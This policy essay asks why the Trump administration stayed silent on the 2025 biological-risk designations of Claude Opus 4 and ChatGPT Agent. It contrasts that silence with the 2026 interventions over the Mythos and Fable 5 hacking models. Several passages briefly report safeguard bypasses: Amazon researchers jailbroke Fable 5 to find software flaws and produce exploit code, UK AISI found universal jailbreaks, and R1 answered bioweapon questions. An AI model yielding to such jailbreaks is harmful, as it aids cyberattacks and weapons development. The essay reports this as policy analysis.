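In its response to a public request for ideas for the AI Action Plan, Anthropic wrote that its own tests had revealed the improvement and that voluntary exercises with the American and British AI safety institutes had confirmed it. The footnote on those exercises cites a page about an older model, so it would not have helped a skeptical reader much. But OSTP staff could have asked their colleagues at the Commerce Department about the exercises.

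Anthropic expected dramatic advances within two to four years, particularly in abilities relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also reported testing R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for anyone to download. R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking was obviously malicious. Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to threaten national security directly, but it wanted the government to be able to check whether later models were.

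Anthropic therefore asked the White House to keep the AI Safety Institute and build on its agreements with developers. It wanted NIST to design national security tests with the intelligence agencies and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, using classified computers where necessary. It also proposed classified channels for AI companies and intelligence agencies to share information about threats. It argued that testing should become compulsory if there was evidence of critical risks to national security, but did not ask for this straight away because it thought the government first needed the means to gather and weigh such evidence.

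A busy official could have missed Anthropic's passage on biology, but other organizations were sending similar warnings. Anthropic's letter was one of about 10,000 responses, and the passage takes up a few paragraphs of a long document that also covers chip exports, government purchasing of AI and a target of 50 gigawatts of new power capacity by 2027. NTI (2025) told the White House on 14 March that people could misuse AI to cause a global biological catastrophe. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) devoted its submission to preventing the use of AI for biological weapons and promoting AI tools that would help in responding to them.

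The administration then did much of what these groups had suggested. It kept the institute, renaming it CAISI, and in the Action Plan told it to test advanced models for weapons risks. Hopkins wrote that the plan's requirement on DNA screening had been one of her center's main recommendations. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission. Anthropic had an interest in stressing its agreement with the administration, and the plan's drafters may have got the same ideas elsewhere. Even so, it is hard to believe that they had not noticed the risk.

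Officials could have known about the general risk and still missed the two designations, though this is less likely for OpenAI's. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the company briefed the administration after concluding in the summer of 2025 that its models were close to the High level, and that more than 50 government experts attended its July summit on biodefense. The article does not name the officials briefed, so they may not have been senior enough to speak for the White House.

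### Who was left in White House biosecurity

Even if officials noticed the warnings, the government needed staff responsible for acting on them. Former officials who spoke anonymously to the Inquirer said that as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security at the end of Biden's term. These staff coordinated the many agencies that deal with biological hazards and gave senior officials scientific advice. Most had left by the summer of 2025.

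Some of this staff worked in the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which a 2022 law required the White House to set up. A former leader of the office, writing for Think Global Health, says it had more than 20 experts under Biden, though NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* puts the peak at 15. Trump's administration inherited six of them and did not appoint a director in 2025. All six had left by the end of June.

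The other main group was the biosecurity directorate of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's staff for foreign and defense policy. Gerald Parker led it. He was a veteran of three federal departments and had commanded the Army's research institute for infectious diseases. In February, CBS News and other outlets had reported that he would run the pandemic office, and a former Biden official called him a very good choice. NOTUS still describes him as that office's appointed leader. Think Global Health says he was never appointed to that post and instead became the NSC's senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response. This account is probably right, since its author had helped run the pandemic office and gives Parker's exact title.

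Parker resigned in July 2025. STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns* (30 July) called his departure a sign of broader disarray. Think Global Health says his resignation left the directorate empty. But in a summary reposted by hogvet51 in *Federal Infrastructure Devoid of Pandemic Preparedness*, Katherine Eban, who wrote the STAT article, counted one remaining part-time staffer and said Parker had been "stymied" for months.

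When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May, the White House still had a senior biosecurity specialist with a small team. On the day STAT reported the specialist's resignation, Kratsios answered a question about biological risk at CSIS. By then, the White House directorate that would normally have advised him had at most one part-time employee.

Kratsios and the national security adviser, Marco Rubio, were the senior officials most responsible for the subject, but both had much wider jobs. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* lists Rubio as secretary of state as well. The Inquirer's sources described a changing handful of stand-ins on biosecurity, including an Air Force doctor, two people from the CIA who knew little about the subject, someone on part-time loan from the research organization RAND, and a junior fellow without a security clearance. Reorganizations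 also broke up the parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office that dealt with biological threats.

Most of this account comes from people who had worked in the offices and had reason to think them important. But the White House did not deny it. When the Inquirer asked about the staffing changes, an official defended the administration's policies. In July 2026 the White House brought in Sara Brenner, a health official, to lead the pandemic office, and Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist, to direct biological response at the NSC. A spokesperson told NOTUS that three White House councils were sharing the work on pandemics.

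These departures could explain the silence even if nobody chose it. Parker's team would have been a natural choice to draft a statement on Opus 4 or ChatGPT Agent, or to tell Rubio that the designations mattered. CAISI's testers remained, but they worked at the Commerce Department and did not speak for the president. However, the administration had let these posts fall vacant and left them unfilled for about a year, which suggests that its priorities, as well as gaps in its knowledge, contributed to the silence.

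### Sacks and the charge of fear-mongering

The best evidence of disbelief is a dispute from October 2025, which began with an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who led its policy work. According to Axios' *New AI battle*, Clark argued that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity and that society had to face the danger before it could tame the technology. He called AI a "real and mysterious creature".

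David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, replied on 14 October by accusing Anthropic of "fear-mongering". He also said the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The White House had backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic had called it "too blunt" and, after it failed, endorsed a major AI bill in California.

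Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a week later. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) quotes him as saying that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics". He wrote that the company and the administration wanted the same thing, and listed ways Anthropic had worked with federal agencies under Trump. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), he also strongly agreed with Vice President Vance about the value of AI in areas such as medicine and disease prevention. Sacks was still accusing Amodei of seeking regulatory capture in August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

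Albergotti took Sacks to mean that all the talk of AI safety was a commercial tactic. He disagreed, and thought Clark and Amodei were sincere. An official who did see safety talk as a commercial tactic would have had little reason to take the designation of Opus 4 at face value. The official could have seen the ASL-3 protections as advertising for a safer product, or as preparation for rules that only a rich company could afford to follow.

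Distrust of Anthropic explains the White House's silence about Anthropic much better than its silence about OpenAI. OpenAI made nearly the same claim about ChatGPT Agent two months after Anthropic's, and it was on better terms with the administration. Axios noted that Amodei had been absent from White House technology events while OpenAI attended. If distrust were the main reason, officials should have found it easier to acknowledge OpenAI's warning, but they did not acknowledge either company's.

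Sacks was also one of the three officials responsible for the Action Plan, which warned that AI could help malicious people make pathogens. He may have left that passage to others, or accepted that the danger was possible while thinking Anthropic exploited it. His posts were about regulation and do not appear to have disputed the biological test results. They are good evidence that a senior official distrusted Anthropic's motives, but weak evidence that the White House thought the risk was imaginary.

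### The priorities Vance set in Paris

Vice President JD Vance had made the administration's order of priorities public before either company acted. On 11 February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris, he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists four aims:

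- making American AI technology the world's standard
- avoiding excessive regulation
- keeping ideological bias out of AI
- ensuring that AI benefits workers

He warned that too much regulation could cripple the industry, which Adamson and Madhani (2025) described as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. The Spectator's transcript, *Read*, opens with his line that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

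*Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a sympathetic commentary, quotes Vance denying that "all concerns about safety go out the window". He was mainly criticising European regulation, three months before the release of Opus 4. None of his four aims ruled out testing models for weapons risks, and the administration later supported such tests.

But officials could tell from the speech which kinds of statement would be welcome. A cabinet secretary who publicly endorsed Anthropic's decision would have drawn attention to a danger in an American product, and might have strengthened the case for regulation. An official could have accepted everything in the Opus 4 system card and still seen nothing to gain by commenting. Kratsios's answer at CSIS in July, that such risks mattered but should not dominate policy, fits this explanation well.

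The administration could put growth first without neglecting biological risk. All governments rank their aims, and Vance could reasonably have thought that losing the lead in AI to China would make the country less safe. The charge of neglect is stronger if giving biological risk a low priority kept the administration from doing work it considered necessary. Its order on biological research allows a fairly direct check of whether this happened.

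### The order on biological research

Trump signed the order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025) on 5 May 2025, seventeen days before Anthropic released Opus 4. The order does not mention AI and is mainly about dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or easier to spread. It criticizes Biden's oversight of such work and his funding of research in China.

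The order also covered companies that sell synthetic DNA. Biden's 2024 framework had told federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screened purchases, and the new order told OSTP to revise or replace it. Trump wanted screening to be "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable", with penalties for researchers who broke the rules. The order set three deadlines.

| Task | Deadline | What happened |
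|---|---|---|
| New DNA screening framework | 90 days, or 3 August 2025 | Issued on 5 November 2026 |
| New policy on dangerous research | 120 days, or 2 September 2025 | Issued in July 2026 |
| Strategy for research without federal funding, including DNA screening | 180 days, or 1 November 2025 | Not public when NOTUS reported in July 2026 |

For 15 months after the August deadline, the government had not replaced rules it had already said needed replacing. A notice on *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a web page of the federal health preparedness agency ASPR, said it would be updated when the new framework was ready. In a letter to Kratsios on 24 June 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, complained that more than 400 days had passed and it was unclear whether a new framework existed (Ossoff (2026)). He connected the delay with AI and asked whether OSTP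 needed more authority from Congress.

A former official told NOTUS that the policies were late because the people working on them at the NSC and OSTP kept leaving. Parker's resignation in the month before the screening framework was due is consistent with this account. A White House official gave a different reason, telling the Inquirer that the administration was strengthening a Biden-era policy that was inadequate and technically limited.

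The finished policy partly supports the official's account. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. They must use screening software that NIST has verified, keep records for at least eight years and report suspicious orders. New benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that verified software has not authorized. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Biden's framework relied much more on suppliers vouching for themselves.

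These improvements may have justified part of the delay, but not leaving the interim rules in doubt. The new rules will not be fully in force until October 2027, and they leave out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. NTI points out that suppliers serving only such customers have little reason to pay for screening. Two bipartisan bills in Congress could extend screening to the whole market.

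*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, gives three American experts' views on the new US rules for synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford considered the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work in time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the rules, but worried that a determined buyer could stay below the 50-unit limit by ordering short pieces from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules do not cover synthesizers already in use, and that someone could alter a pathogen without ordering DNA.

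The delay is the best evidence that biosecurity ranked low, because the administration missed its own target. It is weaker evidence about AI in particular, because Trump ordered the screening as part of a campaign against gain-of-function research, and the Action Plan connected it with AI only in July 2025. The July 2026 policy on dangerous research goes a little further on AI. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that OSTP will convene a group of agencies to watch developments in AI and biology. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved.

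### The case that the government acted on biosecurity

The administration's defenders can argue that it responded to the danger and saw no need to comment on individual products. The White House official who spoke to the Inquirer called the administration's commitment to addressing the risks of AI and biology "clear and ongoing". In May 2025, NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* placed Trump's order in a long bipartisan tradition of guarding against biological catastrophe and praised its plans for DNA screening. It also warned that the order threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics.

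A good practical argument for this approach is that DNA screening works whichever model a buyer has consulted. Government pressure on Anthropic might have made Claude safer but would not have affected R1, which anyone could download and which Anthropic had found would answer dangerous questions. Screening also works if a criminal steals an American model or gets past its filters. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the conservative think tank AEI, argues for covering every supplier and notes that the Action Plan treated screening as a critical safeguard.

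The AI companies agreed with much of this. OpenAI had called for stronger screening in June 2025, a month before its designation. A year later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed FAI's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), which asked Congress to make screening compulsory. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes a rare combination of support from both parties and the industry. Screening was therefore a widely supported option for officials who wanted to reduce biological risk without regulating AI.

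The government was also working on defenses. At the Pentagon, a former leader of the first Trump administration's COVID vaccine program is helping to use AI to speed up protection against future pandemics. But the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank cited by the Inquirer, found that biosecurity spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in the first year of Trump's second term, and that the administration had proposed further cuts. It concluded that the budget request did not match the administration's rhetoric.

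No official seems to have said publicly that the White House ignored the designations because it preferred to control materials. The explanation also fits the timing poorly, because the DNA screening that was supposed to make comment on products unnecessary was unfinished in the summer of 2025, and most of the White House specialists who could have finished it had left. Screening also cannot address all of the companies' concerns. It would not stop someone from making a nerve agent or extracting a plant toxin such as abrin, one of the subjects of OpenAI's quizzes.

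Officials did not have to choose between the two approaches. They could have cited the companies' warnings as a reason to finish the screening framework by 3 August, without new regulation of AI or a judgment on whether either model was dangerous.

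## What the government's public interventions of 2026 show about 2025

In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline, three days after their release. The same administration had not responded publicly to the biological-risk designations of Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025. Its actions in 2026 help test the four explanations for that silence, because each implies a different response to a more dangerous system.

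### What each explanation predicts

If officials stayed quiet in 2025 because the evidence was weak, they would probably respond once someone clearly demonstrated a danger, and stay quiet about uncertain ones. If they stayed quiet because they accepted company self-governance, they would probably leave a developer alone as long as it withheld a risky model or added safeguards to it, and they would hesitate to overrule its judgment.

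If officials preferred private channels, they would call the company and send in testers, and the public would hear about it only if that failed or someone leaked it. If biological risk was a low priority for them, they would respond when a danger touched something they already cared about, such as government networks or competition with China, and even then biology would get little attention.

These predictions overlap, since the government would respond to a proven threat to its own networks under almost any explanation. The more useful evidence is how good officials' information was when they acted and what they did about biology after they began intervening.

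### Mythos Preview and the dispute with the Pentagon

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not release to the public because of its skill at hacking. According to the Bloomberg editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), the company said Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic briefed the government and gave the model to a limited group of companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It called the arrangement Project Glasswing.

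Anthropic was on bad terms with the Trump administration at the time. Early in the year, talks had broken down over how the Defense Department could use Claude in classified work. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it in fully autonomous weapons or to watch Americans, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be free to use it for any purpose the Pentagon considered lawful. In February Trump wrote that his administration "will not do business with them again!", and Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a term usually reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the label in two federal courts. In March a judge blocked enforcement of Trump's instruction that all agencies stop using Anthropic's products.

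Mythos made the White House friendlier to Anthropic. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, planned to discuss the model with Dario Amodei, the company's CEO, ten days after its announcement. Federal agencies began testing the model despite the Pentagon's label, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. Hegseth remained hostile and told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran the company.

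David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in October 2025 and had apparently left his White House post by April 2026, told podcast listeners to take Mythos seriously. He said people should always ask whether an Anthropic warning was a tactic, but he called the hacking danger "more on the real side" because a model that gets better at writing code also gets better at finding flaws in it. A critic who distrusted Anthropic could therefore still accept its warning when he understood how the danger arose, but in 2025 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could make such a short argument about biology.

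### The May agreements and the June order

In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The lack of one with xAI had mattered when the company released Grok 4 in July 2025. But participation remained voluntary, so the new agreements extended the existing system to more companies without giving Commerce any power over them.

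Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that White House officials were also considering a stronger measure, an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models, perhaps including a review before release. Some officials wanted the government to have only early access, with no power to block a model.

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in late May the White House invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the signing of an executive order, then canceled the event after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to get in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a nearly identical order, which lets developers give the government access to a model for up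 to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, down from up to 90 days in the May draft.

The published text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is almost entirely about hacking. Trump told several agencies to develop a classified way to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic intelligence and code-breaking, decides which models qualify. Companies can choose whether to take part, and the order cannot be used to create a compulsory license.

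The order sets a threshold and a procedure for hacking and assigns a responsible official, but it does not mention biology, although the Action Plan had covered both biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would therefore fall outside the new process. The drafters may have thought that CAISI's agreements already covered biology.

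Officials finished the voluntary framework in August. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that they had still not published it.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners doing defensive security work.

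At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, access to either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

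Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a notice that tells a single company that it needs an export license. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security
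- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows Commerce to require a license where an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia

Both grounds are open to challenge. Commerce said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that someone using Fable sees only its answers and never its weights or code. The essay also calls it odd that Commerce cited a rule about particular countries to restrict foreign nationals of every country. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

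Commerce gave few reasons, and Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. The concern came from researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Four days later, Sy and Hudgins reported on PBS News that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken the matter to the White House.

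Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau for export controls, gave a fuller official account to a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would not confirm that Jassy had called and said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Other departments had not formally reviewed it. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said CAISI was the part of Commerce that assessed models.

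The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) adds that a group linked to China was suspected of having gained access to Mythos 5. It also quotes Sacks, still identified by his White House title, as saying that Anthropic put "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" when officials asked it to fix the problem.

### Whether biological weapons were among the reasons

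These accounts mention biological weapons only in passing. The reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS that officials feared users could get past safeguards "designed to avoid cyberattacks, bioweapons, and other bad things". He mentioned bioweapons to describe the safeguards' purpose, and he noted that few details of Amazon's findings were public.

The more specific evidence all concerns hacking, including Amazon's tests and the changes Anthropic later made. No official is known to have said that the weakness would have helped anyone with biology. Commerce's choice of legal grounds also suggests that its concern was not biology. It relied on the export regulations' section about military intelligence, although a separate section, 744.4, covers items that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons.

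### Anthropic's objections and the settlement

Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. It argued that Amazon's technique was narrow, that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set up a transparent process based on technical facts.

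Anthropic's later tests supported its case. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tried, including the older and much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Ramkumar said many security experts who had seen Amazon's report also considered the government's action excessive.

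The two sides settled in less than three weeks. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 American companies and federal agencies among them. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter stops Amazon's technique over 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often.

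According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order. Kessler did not say in testimony what CAISI had concluded before Lutnick signed the letter.

In return for the settlement, or at least alongside it, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, quick reports of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote publicly that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

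### How much carries back to 2025

The government's silence in 2025 was not due to a lack of legal power. Both provisions Lutnick cited were already in force when Anthropic released Opus 4, so Commerce could have sent a similar letter then, with the same doubts about whether a court would uphold it. Export controls are poorly suited to the danger Anthropic had described, since a novice planning an attack may well be an American, but officials who wanted to intervene could have used them as an excuse.

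The events of 2026 partly support the idea that officials were waiting for better evidence in 2025. The Mythos case fits this explanation well, because Anthropic could show a long list of real software flaws, and UK AISI tested the model and called it a "step up" from earlier ones. The June order is harder to explain this way, because officials acted within days on a report that many specialists thought minor.

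The two can be reconciled, because by June nobody disputed that the underlying model could hack, so officials only had to doubt its safeguards to intervene. In 2025 it was still uncertain whether Opus 4 or ChatGPT Agent had the dangerous ability at all. Officials may want proof that a model has such an ability, and then tolerate very little doubt about its safeguards. That would also help to explain why UK AISI's seven universal jailbreaks of early versions of ChatGPT Agent drew no public reaction from Washington, although OpenAI had also patched them.

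The White House's action in June 2026 makes it seem less likely that the government supported company self-governance on principle. In April, the White House did not overturn Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview, but in June it overruled the company's judgment of its own safeguards. Officials might still have believed in self-governance in 2025 and changed their minds when the models improved.

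The administration still supported self-policing by AI companies in late 2026. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Because the administration brought the companies together to endorse self-policing publicly in 2026, its silence in 2025 is a little harder to read as approval, though by late 2026 it was also under more pressure to be seen doing something about AI.

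Private contact came before public action throughout the June dispute. Amodei spoke to officials in three calls, and Bove cites a Politico report that they had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Even the order was a confidential letter, which the public learned about from Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) added only that an unnamed official had confirmed that Commerce sent it. These officials do prefer to deal with companies privately, so a quiet request to Anthropic in May 2025 would have been in character. But journalists learned about the June 2026 calls within days, while no account of similar calls about Opus 4 has appeared in a year and a half. This may be partly because reporters were paying much less attention in 2025, and no product was withdrawn that would have prompted them to ask.

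The quarrel with the Pentagon makes these interventions harder to interpret. Hegseth connected the June controls with his department's decision to end its contract with Anthropic, which he called "the right move", and Ramkumar said many people were asking whether the order was about AI or about Anthropic. If hostility explains much of the June order, the order is weak evidence of how officials weigh danger. However, Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer also limited its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The White House was evidently worried about hacking by more than one company's models, even if it treated Anthropic more harshly.

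### Why hacking drew a response first

Officials had practical reasons to respond to hacking sooner than to biology, whatever they thought of the two dangers.

| | Hacking | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| How to demonstrate the danger | Run the model on real software and check the flaws it finds | Written tests and harmless laboratory tasks, since nobody can safely try the whole process |
| What an attacker needs besides the model | Mostly a computer | Materials, equipment, practical skill and time |
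| What defenders can do with early access | Use the same model to find and repair flaws | Work on vaccines, detection and DNA screening, which takes months or years |
| Who is directly exposed | Government networks, banks and large technology companies | The general public |

The government also wanted to use Mythos. Early access to a hacking model lets agencies protect their own networks, which gave the White House a reason to talk to Anthropic that it did not have with Opus 4. The NSA was also an obvious body to put in charge, whereas responsibility for biology is more scattered. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes oversight of laboratories as a mixture of federal law, guidance and self-governance, with no single statute covering all of it.

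Despite these differences, a successful biological attack could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, and software can be patched after an incident in a way that a spreading disease cannot. But because of the differences, the strong reaction to Mythos is poor evidence that officials would have reacted to an equally advanced biological model. Their response to companies' further warnings about biology is better evidence.

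### Federal reactions to later biological warnings

Anthropic and OpenAI have continued to treat new models as potentially dangerous in biology, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Haiku 5.5 in October 2026. The White House and federal agencies are not known to have issued a statement responding to any of these later designations. An official may have mentioned one in passing, but there is no known response comparable to the June letter or Kessler's testimony.

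Officials did start to pay more attention to the subject. In August 2026 the Philadelphia Inquirer reported that OpenAI, the White House and half a dozen agencies had recently held a series of briefings on biological risk. It said the administration had become interested in overseeing unreleased models because of their hacking ability, and that concern about biology came later. It also cited a Politico report of a new initiative involving the White House cybersecurity office and a senior health official. Ebola was another cause of the increased attention. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, the White House reopened its pandemic office in the spring after an outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

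In September Anthropic reported that its systems had blocked a request for Claude's help with a grant application. The application was for research on making the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, spread more easily and evade immunity (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). This was more concrete than a test score. The company had promised in June to show officials its reports on misuse before publishing them, so the government probably knew about this one in advance.

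The September accord, signed 19 days after that report, includes biosecurity among the risks that companies should control. It is the closest the administration has come to publicly answering the companies' biological warnings, but it is not known to refer to any designation.

Raj Panjabi, who led biosecurity work in President Biden's White House, objects that the accord lets companies decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) argues that AI crossed a biological threshold in 2026 and "nothing followed", because nobody had decided beforehand what should happen. Panjabi contrasts this with 2023, when bird flu infected a father and daughter in Cambodia. His team had agreed in advance to escalate if they saw sustained spread between people. They compared local hospital data with earlier years, found no sign of such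 spread, and did not alert the president.

This suggests a less deliberate form of neglect, in which no procedure required officials to decide whether to respond, so none of them chose to ignore the companies. When a model crosses a company's threshold, the company applies its own safeguards, but no federal policy ties the threshold to a government decision. Trump's June order began to create that link for hacking. Panjabi's own party had not created one for biology while it held the White House.

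Panjabi wants the government to watch for evidence that someone without advanced training has used AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert. Neither company had such evidence in 2025, so the designations would not have met his condition for action. But he wants independent evaluators to look for that evidence before a model is released, instead of relying on what companies choose to disclose.
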